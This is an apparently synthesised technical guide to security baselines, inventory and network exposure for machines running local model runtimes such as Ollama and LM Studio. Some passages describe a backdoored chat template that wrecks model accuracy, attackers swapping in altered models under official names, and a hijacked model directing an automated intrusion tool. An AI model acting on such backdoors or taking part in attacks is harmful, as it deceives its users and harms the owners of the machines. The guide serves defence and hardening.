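# Security baselines for devices that run local AI models

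## Local model runtimes and the attacks the controls address

A local AI model runs on hardware that its user or the user's employer controls. Most people who use a language model instead send their text to a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which runs the model on its own servers. Open-weight models can run locally because their developers publish the trained numbers (the weights) for anyone to download. People run models locally for privacy, to save money or to work offline. A runtime is the program that loads a model's files and produces its output. Common runtimes include Ollama, LM Studio, llama.cpp and vLLM. A security baseline is the set of minimum security settings required on every machine of a given class. On machines that run local models, the baseline has to cover the runtime, the files it loads and everything it can read.

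Ollama and LM Studio are both built on llama.cpp, an open-source C++ library, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026), a study of the traces that all three leave on Windows and Linux machines. A flaw in llama.cpp can therefore also affect the other two. All three use the GGUF file format, which packs a model's weights, tokenizer and metadata into one file.

### The path of one request

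A runtime that listens for requests on a port is a model server, even on a laptop with one user. For example, when someone types a question into a chat window on a laptop with Ollama, the chat window sends the question, the earlier messages and the name of a model to port 11434 at 127.0.0.1. It sends them as an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to a website. A port is a number the operating system uses to direct network traffic to the right program. The address 127.0.0.1, or loopback, refers to the same machine, and only programs on that machine can reach it directly. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the program listens at this address and port unless someone changes a setting named OLLAMA_HOST.

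If the model is not yet in memory, the runtime opens the model files in its own folder and copies the weights into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model's calculations fastest. If the model doesn't fit, part of it goes into the computer's ordinary memory. The runtime then applies the chat template, a short script that comes with the model and combines the system instructions and the messages into a single text. The tokenizer converts this text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Through the graphics driver, the runtime uses the GPU to compute the probability of each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete, converting the tokens back into letters and sending them to the chat window as they are generated. By default, Ollama then keeps the model in memory for five minutes so that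 a second question gets a faster answer.

A coding tool uses the same route but sends more. Its request may include source files, error messages and a list of tools, such as functions that read or write a file. The model can reply with a request to use one of these tools, which the coding tool then carries out on the machine. A corrupted reply can therefore change files, whereas in a chat window it would mislead a reader.

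Local models can run without opening a network port. A user can chat with a model in LM Studio, a desktop application that includes a llama.cpp engine, or run llama.cpp from the command line. But LM Studio can also act as a model server, and llama.cpp comes with a server program, so a machine without Ollama may still have a model server listening for connections.

### The parts an attacker can reach

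The runtime reads large binary files and takes requests from other programs, and an attacker can exploit mistakes in how it does either. One such mistake is CVE-2026-7482 (a CVE is the public identifier of a known software vulnerability). INCIBE, in *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), explains that Ollama before version 0.17.1 could read past the end of its buffer when it processed a model file that declared more data than it held. The extra memory might contain API keys, system prompts or other current users' conversations, and an attacker could upload it as part of a new model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* adds that neither creating nor uploading the model requires authentication.

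A runtime's updater replaces the program, so whoever controls what it downloads controls the runtime. In *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), CERT Polska reported two flaws in the updater of Ollama for Windows. The function that should have verified downloaded updates returned success for every file. The other flaw let a hostile server choose where the download was saved, including the folder of programs that Windows starts at login. CERT Polska lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable and warns that others may be.

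The attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must control the reply that Ollama receives when it checks for updates, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (RCE is remote code execution, the running of an attacker's program from afar). That means breaking into the update infrastructure, intercepting the traffic with a forged certificate, or already having access to the machine. The macOS version did check signatures. Striga, the firm that found the flaws, saw the same Windows code in every release up to 0.22.0, and version 0.23.0 also came out without a fix. A Windows machine that closed the memory flaw, CVE-2026-7482, by automatically fetching version 0.17.1 did so through an updater that would have accepted a forged update.

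Ollama's network interface handles model management as well as chat, and Ollama publishes a specification that covers both. The table lists the five operations that matter most to a defender. In the table, a registry is a server that stores models for download.

| Operation | What it does | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| List | Returns the names, sizes and hashes of the models on the machine | Learn what is there to copy or replace |
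| Pull | Downloads a model from a registry | Fill the disk, or bring in a model that nobody has vetted |
| Create | Builds a model from an existing one or from a file, with its own system prompt and template | Put altered instructions behind a familiar name |
| Push | Uploads a model to a registry | Carry a private model, or data hidden in one, off the machine |
| Delete | Removes a model | Stop the work of everyone who relies on it |

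Ollama states that its local interface requires no authentication, so anyone who can query a model can also replace or delete it. Server software usually puts such tasks behind an administrator's login. In Ollama's own example, a delete request contains little more than the model's name. Pull and push requests also accept an option that allows insecure connections, so the sender decides whether the transfer is protected. Defenders therefore have to treat port 11434 as an administrative interface. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) shows that attackers already do, reporting 3,983 attempts to pull, create, push or delete models on decoy servers over 84 days.

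Attackers can target model files even when the runtime has no flaw. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports tests of a chat template containing a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker can trigger. With the backdoor active, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 95% to below 8% in all four runtimes tested (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Accuracy stayed close to normal in the other test conditions. A user who tries a new model with a few ordinary questions would probably not notice the backdoor, and changing the runtime would not help.

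The runtime relies on the graphics driver, part of which runs inside the operating system's kernel with far more privilege than the runtime. An attacker who controls one program can use a flaw in that part to take over the whole machine. The driver also comes from a different supplier and needs its own updates.

The last target is the data the runtime can reach. Murtuza entered ten prompts in each program, shut the machines down and searched the disks. LM Studio's conversation files contained all ten prompts and their answers. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed at its command line, but no answers and nothing sent through the interface on the port. LM Studio also keeps text extracted from attached documents, which can remain after the originals are gone, and a folder of credentials, which may be in plain text. A runtime that runs under the user's account can read most of what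 the user can, including source code and the keys to other systems. On Linux, Ollama's standard installer creates a separate account for the server, which limits what the server can read.

### What leaves with the provider

Ollama says it does not see users' prompts when they run models locally. That assurance covers only local models, but the same program can also send requests to models in Ollama's cloud. Once someone has signed in, requests through the local port can use that account too. An organization that wants the privacy of local use has to turn off the cloud features, and Ollama provides a setting to do this.

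A cloud provider also requires a login, can monitor for abuse and stolen keys, and patches its own servers. When a model runs locally, all three jobs fall to the machine's owner. Ollama, for example, requires an API key for direct requests to its cloud but not for requests to the local server. Local use also escapes the provider's monitoring. In one of Murtuza's scenarios, an employee feeds confidential documents to a local model because no outside service will have a record. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, but on Linux someone has to run the install script again.

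### Hashes and signatures

Two of the controls use cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full hash has 64 characters, whatever the size of the input. Ollama's *List models* shows a hash beginning a2af6cc3 for a 3.3-gigabyte copy of the model gemma3. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, a defender can treat them as identical without comparing them byte by byte.

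A hash does not identify who made a file. An attacker who replaces an installer on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. Suppose the installer's hash begins 2cf24dba. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature from that hash and sends the signature with the file. The recipient's computer hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. If someone had altered the file on the way, its hash might begin 185f8db3 and the check would fail. The attacker can compute the new hash but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. A code signature is a digital signature on a program. It shows that a holder of the signer's key signed the program and that nobody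 has changed it since, but not that the program is safe.

### The controls and the attacks they answer

Patching means installing versions that fix known flaws. It protects against attacks on the runtime and the driver. For example, updating to version 0.17.1 fixes CVE-2026-7482. Administrators need an inventory of the machines that run models and the versions they have to know what to patch.

Code signing protects against forged updates and counterfeit installers, provided that something checks the signature before the program runs. An allow-list, or application control, lets only approved programs run, so it can block a hostile program that has already reached the disk. With a strict list in force, Windows would refuse to start an unknown file from the login folder even if a faulty updater had put it there. Neither control stops a poisoned chat template, because the operating system treats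 a model file as data. Defenders can guard against a poisoned template by comparing the hash of the model files with the hash of a reviewed copy.

Segmentation divides a network so that machines can reach only the services they need. It keeps a compromised computer elsewhere in the building from sending commands to the model server. It can also limit the server's outbound connections. A server that can connect only to an approved registry cannot upload data stolen from its memory to an attacker's registry.

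Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two or more different kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a hardware key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Ollama's local interface has no login, so MFA cannot be added to it. MFA belongs instead on the accounts around the runtime, including those for remote login to the server, any gateway in front of the model, and the registry.

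Some attacks will get past all of the controls above. Logging records events, such as which models a server loaded and which requests it received, so that an investigator can work out what an intruder did. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on a machine, raises alerts and can stop them. Elastic's EDR rule *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* runs every five minutes and raises an alert if Ollama has accepted a connection from an outside address. An audit tests whether each machine still has the settings that the baseline requires.

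### Three classes of device

The same runtime needs different settings on different machines. The Center for Internet Security, in *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer*, distinguishes models on endpoints (laptops and desktops), models on an enterprise's own servers, and models that a provider hosts, and finds "radically different security obligations" in each. Provider-hosted models are not local, so that class does not apply here, and it helps to divide endpoints into two groups.

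A personal laptop has one user running a chat application, and it has no reason to accept connections from other machines. Ollama starts at login by default and downloads its own updates, so the updater deserves the closest attention, as do the private documents and conversations on the disk. If the user opens a port at home so that a phone can connect, the port stays open when the laptop joins a hotel network.

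A developer workstation also has one user, but it often has several runtimes, coding tools that act on a model's output, and credentials for source code and cloud accounts. An allow-list is hardest to maintain here because developers frequently compile new programs and because llama.cpp, as Murtuza points out, has no standard installation path and sits wherever the developer downloaded or built it.

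A shared GPU server has to accept connections from other machines, so it can't rely on loopback for protection. It needs network segmentation and a login in front of the runtime. A single leak of memory contents can expose many people's conversations, and a delete request can stop a whole team's work. Strict rules are easier to keep on the server than on a workstation, however, because it runs a small, stable set of programs and usually has an administrator.

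A machine's class should depend on its use, regardless of its form or price. If a developer opens port 11434 so that colleagues can use a workstation's graphics card, the workstation becomes a shared server and the baseline for shared servers applies.

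## Listing the machines that run models and choosing a written baseline

An organization can apply a baseline only to the machines it knows about. A cloud model leaves a contract and an invoice, but an employee can install Ollama to run models locally without anyone else noticing. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026) therefore advises security teams to begin with an inventory of devices and an inventory of software, the first two of the 18 groups of security measures in the Center for Internet Security (CIS) Controls.

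The first step is to list every device, including those not expected to run a model. Under CIS Safeguard *1.1*, which covers device inventories, each entry gives the machine's name, hardware address, owner and department, and whether it is approved to join the network. For machines with a runtime, Zentera's *Local LLM Security* suggests adding the runtime's version, the hash of each model, the address and port on which the runtime listens, and the programs that use it. Zentera sells a product for finding local models, but these fields are worth recording. The listening address, for example, shows whether other machines can reach the runtime.

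### Searching for runtimes

No single search finds every runtime, so an administrator has to run several and merge the results. The quickest is to query installed software through the organization's device-management tool. This query can miss Ollama on Windows if it covers only software installed for all users, because the installer puts the program in the user's own folder. It can also miss Ollama on Linux, where the install script puts the program in /usr/local/bin without adding it to the package manager's records. The script also creates a service and an account named ollama, which an administrator can search for instead. The query also misses llama.cpp and, as Murtuza notes, LM Studio for Linux, which comes as an AppImage, a single file that runs without installation.

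A list of running processes catches some of these. Soto's *From Discovery to Defense*, a guide from the log-analysis company Splunk, gives ollama.exe, lms.exe, llama-run.exe and jan.exe as Windows processes to look for. A list shows only what is running when someone takes it, so logs of every program start are better. Windows records each start as event 4688 when auditing is on, and Microsoft's free monitoring tool Sysmon records it as event 1.

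Soto's ready-made query over these logs needs adjustment. It matches any process with "jan" in its name, which will include unrelated programs. It also has no term for vLLM, which can run as a Python module. The process then appears as "python", and the runtime's name is only in the full command line. The query's filter looks for "lmstudio" as one word, while a later line allows for "LM Studio" with a space. Splunk's *Detection*, a page on a similar rule, warns that developers with permission to run models will also trigger it. Those matches are false positives for an alert, but an inventory should include those developers' machines.

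The next search is for listening ports. The table lists the usual default ports and the replies that Praetorian's *Introducing Julius* uses to tell the runtimes apart.

| Runtime | Usual port | Default address | Identifying reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 11434 | 127.0.0.1 | The text "Ollama is running" |
| LM Studio | 1234 | 127.0.0.1, once the user starts the server | A model list at /api/v0/models |
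| llama.cpp | 8080 | 127.0.0.1 | A server header that names llama.cpp |
| vLLM | 8000 | Check on each machine | A model list with the server header "uvicorn", and a version page |

A scan from another computer misses every runtime that listens only on loopback, which is the default for the first three. The administrator should therefore list listening ports on the machine itself, with `ss -ltnp` on Linux or `Get-NetTCPConnection` in Windows PowerShell. Both show the address each program listens on, and `0.0.0.0` means that the program accepts connections on all of the machine's network addresses. Users often choose this for convenience. In a tutorial for its own hardware, NVIDIA tells readers to start LM Studio's server on `0.0.0.0`, and LM Studio's *Serve on Local Network* describes a switch that moves the server from loopback to the machine's local network address.

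The port number alone is weak evidence, because users can change it and many other programs use 8000 and 8080. Praetorian's open-source tool Julius sends a few ordinary web requests to an open port and compares the replies with those of more than 17 AI services. Zenity, a security company, recorded outsiders probing its decoy servers in much the same way tens of thousands of times between February and June 2026, so defenders have good reason to look first. A port search won't find someone who only chats in LM Studio's window, because LM Studio opens a port only after the user starts the server. An outside scan also misses LM Link, which, according to Zentera, connects LM Studio on different machines through an encrypted channel without opening an inbound port.

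Model files are easy to spot because they are large, often several gigabytes. Splunk's *Analytics Story* lists .gguf, .ggml and safetensors as the file types to watch for. A search by file type misses Ollama's models because Ollama names each file after its hash and gives it no extension. Administrators can find these models by checking the first four bytes of every file above a few hundred megabytes, since GGUF files begin with "GGUF". This check also finds renamed copies and models in unusual places, such as a folder the user set with OLLAMA_MODELS. It doesn't identify safetensors files, which vLLM commonly loads, so administrators still need to search for those by extension.

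The default model folders are worth checking separately. According to Ollama, its models are in .ollama/models in the user's home folder on Windows and macOS, and in /usr/share/ollama/.ollama/models on Linux. For LM Studio, Soto gives the folder .cache/lm-studio, but Murtuza also found its data in .lmstudio. A script can read the path in use from a file named .lmstudio-home-pointer. LM Studio can leave folders behind when a user removes a model, so finding a folder does not prove that anyone still runs one. DNS logs help to date a download because they show when a machine looked up huggingface.co or ollama.com, but they miss models copied from a colleague's drive.

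A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from the rest of the system. Ollama publishes a container image, and a copy run from it does not appear among the host's installed software. The administrator should list all of the container engine's containers, including stopped ones, and its stored images. On a Linux host, Ollama's container data is normally in /var/lib/docker/volumes/ollama/_data, where the file search can also find it. On Windows and macOS, Docker Desktop keeps containers inside a virtual machine, so searches of the host show little. The engine's list misses containers that start and disappear between checks, as well as those run by a different engine such as Podman.

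Finally, some applications contain a runtime that the user never sees. Jan and GPT4All are desktop chat programs with a built-in runtime, and a llamafile is a single program file that holds both llama.cpp and a model. The software list shows the application but not its runtime. A search for llama.cpp's library files, such as llama.dll on Windows or libllama.so on Linux, finds many of these copies but misses applications that compile the runtime into their own program file, so someone has to keep a list of applications known to bundle one. Each copy needs its own entry because it gets fixes only when the application's maker ships them.

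All the searches on the machine itself depend on management software, which a contractor's laptop or a personal device may not have. A network scan can find a model server on such a machine if the server is open to the network, but it can't find a runtime that listens only on loopback. The inventory should also show how many devices didn't respond, because an administrator can't assume they have no models.

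An administrator can test the searches by preparing a few machines with known installations: LM Studio with its server off, Ollama in a container, llama.cpp compiled in a home folder, and vLLM on an unusual port. If the next inventory misses one of these installations, it will also miss others like it.

### What the published baselines require

For laptops and workstations, the closest fit is the *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). It applies version 8.1 of the CIS Controls to models that generate text and treats models on endpoints as a separate case. CIS considers much of the older advice directly applicable, including asset management, secure configuration and logging. The guide adds measures for the model itself, such as records of where it came from and change control for prompts. CIS also wants enterprises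 to manage models like software, with fixed versions, a registry, integrity checks and rules for retirement. On a laptop with Ollama, that rules out pulling whichever version a registry currently labels "latest".

Sander, who works for Astrix Security, the guide's principal author, stresses that a system prompt is configuration and needs the same change control as any other setting. The guide also uses CIS's implementation groups, graded sets of safeguards that let a small organization start with the basic ones. A later workbook from CIS (2026) puts the guidance into a spreadsheet that a team can filter by asset type and use to record who is responsible for each safeguard and how much of it is done.

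Shared servers have had official guidance for longer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) led the writing of *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the edition from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), the agencies recommend running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, restricting connections with firewall allow-lists, and logging inputs and outputs. They also recommend encrypted connections, authentication on any exposed interface, and phishing-resistant MFA. An Ollama server with its port open to the network doesn't meet the authentication recommendation until someone puts a login in front of it.

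Other parts of that document are stricter than most local models need. The agencies wrote mainly for "high-threat, high-value environments" and suggest requiring two people to access a model's weights. This makes sense for a model fine-tuned on a company's private data, but it does little for a copy of Llama, which anyone can download. The owner of that copy is concerned with whether someone has altered the file.

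The agencies' later guidance deals with that concern. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), tells organizations to keep a registry of model versions they have tested and approved, and to check files with hashes or digital signatures. It also calls for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and a similar list for the model. For hardware, the agencies recommend signed drivers and firmware, verified boot (a check of the system's startup code) and network segmentation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* names agencies from eight countries behind the text, including the NSA. The document has a 2025 copyright notice, but CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain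 risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* dates the NSA's release to March 2026.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats the runtime separately from the model. In its guide for federal civilian agencies, which Paubox dates to July 30, 2026, CISA recommends that agencies list their open-source components, choose projects with active maintainers and apply patches as soon as practical. That advice fits runtimes such as llama.cpp and Ollama. If an open-weight model has an open-source license but its training data is secret, CISA advises treating the model as proprietary software of incomplete origin and applying stricter risk management, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Most popular open-weight models come without their training data, so an agency would have to manage nearly all of them under the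 stricter approach.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet produced a baseline that covers local language models. Its catalog SP 800-53 lists security controls for US government systems, and an overlay adapts the catalog to a particular use. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed its project on overlays for AI from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no full draft of an overlay.

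The schedule has slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST (2026) promised drafts of an overview and a first overlay by the third quarter, which ended in June. The first overlay covers predictive AI, such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The generative AI overlay comes later, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The outline is still useful as a checklist because it includes least privilege, a baseline configuration and measures to stop data leaving the network. NIST has also published a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, but its three focus areas are much broader than the settings of a single machine.

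| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024 | Published, now dated | Shared servers |
| Supply-chain guidance from eight countries | Copyright 2025; NSA release March 2026 | Published | Model files, drivers and components |
| CIS companion guide | April 20, 2026 | Published | All three device classes |
| CIS workbook | July 27, 2026 | Published | Tracking the work |
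| CISA open-source guide | July 30, 2026 | Published, for federal civilian agencies | Runtimes and open-weight models |
| NIST overlays (COSIS) | Outline of January 2026 | No full draft listed | Checklist only |

None of these documents gives settings for a particular runtime. CIS publishes benchmarks with exact settings for products such as Windows and Ubuntu, but there appears to be no official benchmark for Ollama, LM Studio, llama.cpp or vLLM. An organization should check the CIS catalog again before writing its own settings, because a benchmark for its runtime would save much of the work.

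### Adding the runtime to an operating-system baseline

Until such a benchmark exists, the practical approach is to take a general baseline for the operating system and add a short page for each runtime. *Applying CIS Controls to AI Workflows* (Ventura, 2026) explains that both are necessary because AI frameworks are written for organizations that already have ordinary security measures in place, while the older frameworks need interpretation before they fit AI. NIST's outline has the same structure. The overlay covers only the risks that AI adds, and is meant for organizations that have already adopted a standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems.

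On a Windows laptop, the first layer might be the CIS benchmark for Windows or Microsoft's own security baseline. It covers the disk encryption, host firewall, user accounts and system updates that the laptop would need even without a model. The page for Ollama can then be a short list of settings that keep OLLAMA_HOST at its loopback default, turn off cloud features with OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1, fix the model folder and limit which websites and browser extensions may send requests. The LM Studio page would keep "Serve on Local Network" off. The llama.cpp server page would keep the default address and, where other machines need access, require the API key option that Mintlify describes in its copy of the documentation. vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server* shows a similar option.

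Such a setting can fail to reach the program. Ollama reads environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. On Windows, Ollama inherits both the machine's variables and the user's, and the user's value overrides the machine's if they conflict. On macOS, Ollama's documentation gives the command `launchctl setenv`, but its effect lasts only until the machine restarts, so the management tool has to apply it again. On Linux, the value belongs in the service's configuration, but if a developer starts a second copy by hand, that copy takes its values from the developer's session.

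The baseline should therefore include a test of the running program next to each setting. For example, after Ollama restarts with cloud features off, its log contains the line "Ollama cloud disabled: true". The list of listening ports shows which address the program is using.

When the two layers disagree, the stricter value should apply unless the organization has approved an exception with a named owner and an end date. If every machine in a class needs the same exception, it should be written into the baseline for that class. For example, a Linux benchmark may block all inbound connections, but a shared server has to accept some, so its baseline should specify the port and the networks that may connect.

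### An organization with 400 machines

The examples in later sections use a fictional organization whose inventory lists 400 machines with a runtime: 310 laptops, 80 developer workstations and 10 shared GPU servers. The table lists the controls the organization requires. The controls draw on the published guidance, but their division among the classes is a proposal, not an official standard.

| Control | 310 laptops | 80 workstations | 10 shared servers |
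|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Runtime, version, models and listening address | The same, plus containers, self-compiled copies and connected coding tools | The same, plus a named owner and the groups that use the server |
| Network | Loopback only | Loopback only; a workstation that serves others moves to the server class | Inbound from approved networks only; outbound to approved destinations only |
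| Authentication | MFA on the user's work account | MFA on work, source-code and cloud accounts | Login in front of the runtime; MFA for users and administrators |
| Patching | Minimum version for the runtime and graphics driver | The same for every copy, including bundled and self-compiled ones | The same, with a test before each update |
| Program signatures | Check before installation | Check before installation; record the source of self-compiled copies | Check before installation; fix container images by hash |
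| Model files | Approved models only | Approved models for daily work; new ones in an isolated test area | Approved models only, with regular hash checks |
| Allow-list | Enforced | Enforced, with rules for development folders | Enforced, with the shortest list |
| EDR and logs | EDR, with alerts on a newly opened port | The same, plus alerts on programs that the runtime starts | EDR, plus central logs of requests and model changes |
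| Audit | Automated check of settings | Automated check and review of exceptions | Automated check and a connection test from another machine |

The servers make up only 2.5% of the machines but have the longest list of requirements. The laptops are numerous but similar, so a single policy can cover most of them. The workstations will probably take the most work per machine. If developers have no approved way to compile programs and try new models, they will ask for exceptions or work around the baseline. The isolated test area is meant to prevent this. It should contain no source code or credentials, so that a bad model has little to steal or damage.

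## Closing the model server's port and segmenting the network

The organization's baseline restricts model servers on laptops and workstations to loopback and opens shared servers only to approved networks. Many owners elsewhere set neither limit. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, an internet-scanning company, to look for reachable Ollama servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

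About 63,000 of those hosts (36%) appeared in the scans only once. About 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and account for nearly 76% of all observations. An attacker who needs a server that stays online can find one in this group. The hosts are in homes as well as data centers. One classification of the addresses puts 56% in fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. A coarser one puts 32% with the largest cloud providers and another 32% in telecom or residential networks.

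Over 48% of the hosts advertised models that can call tools, which SentinelLABS rates as the most severe risk. The figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama leaves the program that sent the prompt to run the tools, so a stranger's prompt would run them on the stranger's own machine. The owner is in danger when their own coding tool or agent uses the same server, because the stranger can alter the model it relies on.

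### Signs of intruders on open servers

On November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned for open AI servers and read the list of models on each, which includes any model that a stranger has pulled or created. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often bear strangers' traces") (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers, or 54.8%, showed signs of outside access.

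| Sign in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys", some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models pulled from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 |
| Models pulled through free tunnels or from throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| The names gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus together, probably on small renamed models | 1,190 |
| Encoded file paths, for example to the Linux password file | 55 |

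One server can show several signs, so the rows add up to more than 4,209. The downloads from strange addresses probably began as tests. When a server fetches a model from an attacker's address, the attacker learns that it accepts commands and can connect to the outside. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not checked the list in five months.

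Some of these signs are weaker than others. An owner may name a small model gpt-4o so that a program written for OpenAI's service can use it, and a team may pull models from its own registry by IP address. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to name a model after a password file, but Rapid7 could not show that the attackers obtained the files. The method resembles an exploit of CVE-2024-37032, an old flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran. Intruders can also delete the models they add, so some servers with clean lists may have had intruders too.

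An open port can also cost the owner money if they have signed in to Ollama's cloud, because strangers can then use the account. 79% of the open servers listed at least one cloud model. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in.

### What visitors try

A model list records only what visitors left behind, but Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) recorded the requests themselves. They used four honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. The honeypots imitated Ollama's interface but ran no model. Two were on rented cloud servers in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. Over 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, they logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

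Reconnaissance requests, for the model list, the software version or similar details, made up 79.36% of the total. Some of these came from legitimate research scanners. Another 19% were requests for output from a model, and more than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic, such as 7 multiplied by 8. The sender can tell from the answer whether a working model is behind the port.

The remaining 1.4% were the 3,983 attempts to manage models. Nearly all were downloads, from only 45 addresses, and most used made-up names that seem to test whether the server would obey. Some senders went further:

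- 55 download requests gave a file path in place of a model's name, aiming at cloud credentials, private login keys or the password file.
- Others tried to make the server contact internal addresses, including the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials.
- Some requests to create a model carried commands to install a cryptocurrency miner, and 27 contained a note asking the owner for Bitcoin.
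- 29 requests tried to create a model under the name of an official one, which could lead the owner's users to run the altered copy.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) found a similar pattern with 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, a gateway for AI models. The decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks from late October, about three quarters of them inventory requests. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, so an administrator who opens a port for even an afternoon should expect strangers to find it. Blocking known attackers by address gives little protection, since 65% of the addresses in the DTU study contacted only one of its four decoys.

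A decoy without a model reveals little about how attackers use a working model. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that the security company Sysdig observed on June 12, 2026. An attacker had connected an automated attack tool to an Ollama server that listened on a public address without requiring a login. The tool scanned a target, matched the target's software to known flaws, wrote exploits and tried to break in, using the server's model to make decisions at every stage. Because the tool sent its full instructions with each request, Sysdig could see how it worked. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the attacker returned two days later from three other addresses.

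Every target Sysdig saw was on a private practice network, and the attacker rewrote parts of the tool during the first day, so it was probably still in development. Clark acknowledges that the tool could have a legitimate use, but the attacker was using someone else's hardware without permission. The tool also requested commercial models such as gpt-4o-mini, which suggests that the attacker had replaced a paid service with a free server. The owner of such a server would see a busy processor and an open port, but no sign of the attack the model was directing.

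In similar cases between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys to run offensive tools, two of which were automated penetration-testing programs. Other attackers want the machine as well as the model. Akamai found a backdoor on its decoy that could install a cryptocurrency miner and run commands with the rights of the account that runs Ollama. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

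### Why the counts differ

Published counts of exposed servers range from about a thousand to 300,000, largely because they measure different things. Rapid7 counted 7,675 on a single day. The SentinelLABS figure is cumulative, as is that of Xu and colleagues (cited by Elzer and colleagues), who counted 152,137 over 362 days. A cumulative count includes servers that were open for only an hour, and it may count one machine several times if the internet provider keeps giving it new addresses.

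The number of servers found also depends on the search tool. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 through Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the query in April 2026 and found over 25,000. Shodan had become better at recognizing Ollama, which explains part of the increase but probably not all of it. The ranking of countries depends on the method too. Germany came third in the April 2026 search, with 3,550 servers, but first in Rapid7's scan, with 1,306.

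Some large figures cover more than Ollama. Intruder, a security company, gathered just over 2 million hosts to scan, partly by looking for web addresses that begin with "ai" or "llm", and many of those hosts may have no model server. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) attributes the estimate of roughly 300,000 open Ollama servers to Cyera, which gave it when disclosing CVE-2026-7482, the memory leak.

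A server can also be reachable without being usable. For example, it may require a login, although few do. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had a login at the web level. Rapid7 confirmed that it could read each server's model list, but not that the models would respond. Some of the "open servers" are decoys like those at DTU, and the number of decoys in the published counts appears to be unknown.

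The one-day scan and the Shodan searches are the better guides to how many servers are open at any one moment, and they suggest between several thousand and a few tens of thousands. The cumulative counts give a better idea of how many have been open at some point.

### Binding the runtime to loopback

Ollama's documented default is to listen only on loopback, as SentinelLABS also notes, though some articles describe it as open to the network by default. The confusion may come from Ollama's default lack of a login, or from its container example, which opens the port to other machines.

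On a laptop or workstation, the administrator should remove any `OLLAMA_HOST` value or set it to `127.0.0.1:11434`. On Linux, `systemctl show ollama --property=Environment` prints the values in the service's configuration. The llama.cpp server and vLLM accept `--host 127.0.0.1` as a startup option. The runtime needs a restart after any change because it sets its address at startup.

The list of listening ports then shows whether the change worked. An entry of `127.0.0.1:11434` is correct, and `[::1]:11434` is the IPv6 equivalent. `*:11434` and `[::]:11434` are as open as `0.0.0.0:11434`. A specific address such as `192.168.1.20:11434` also lets other machines connect.

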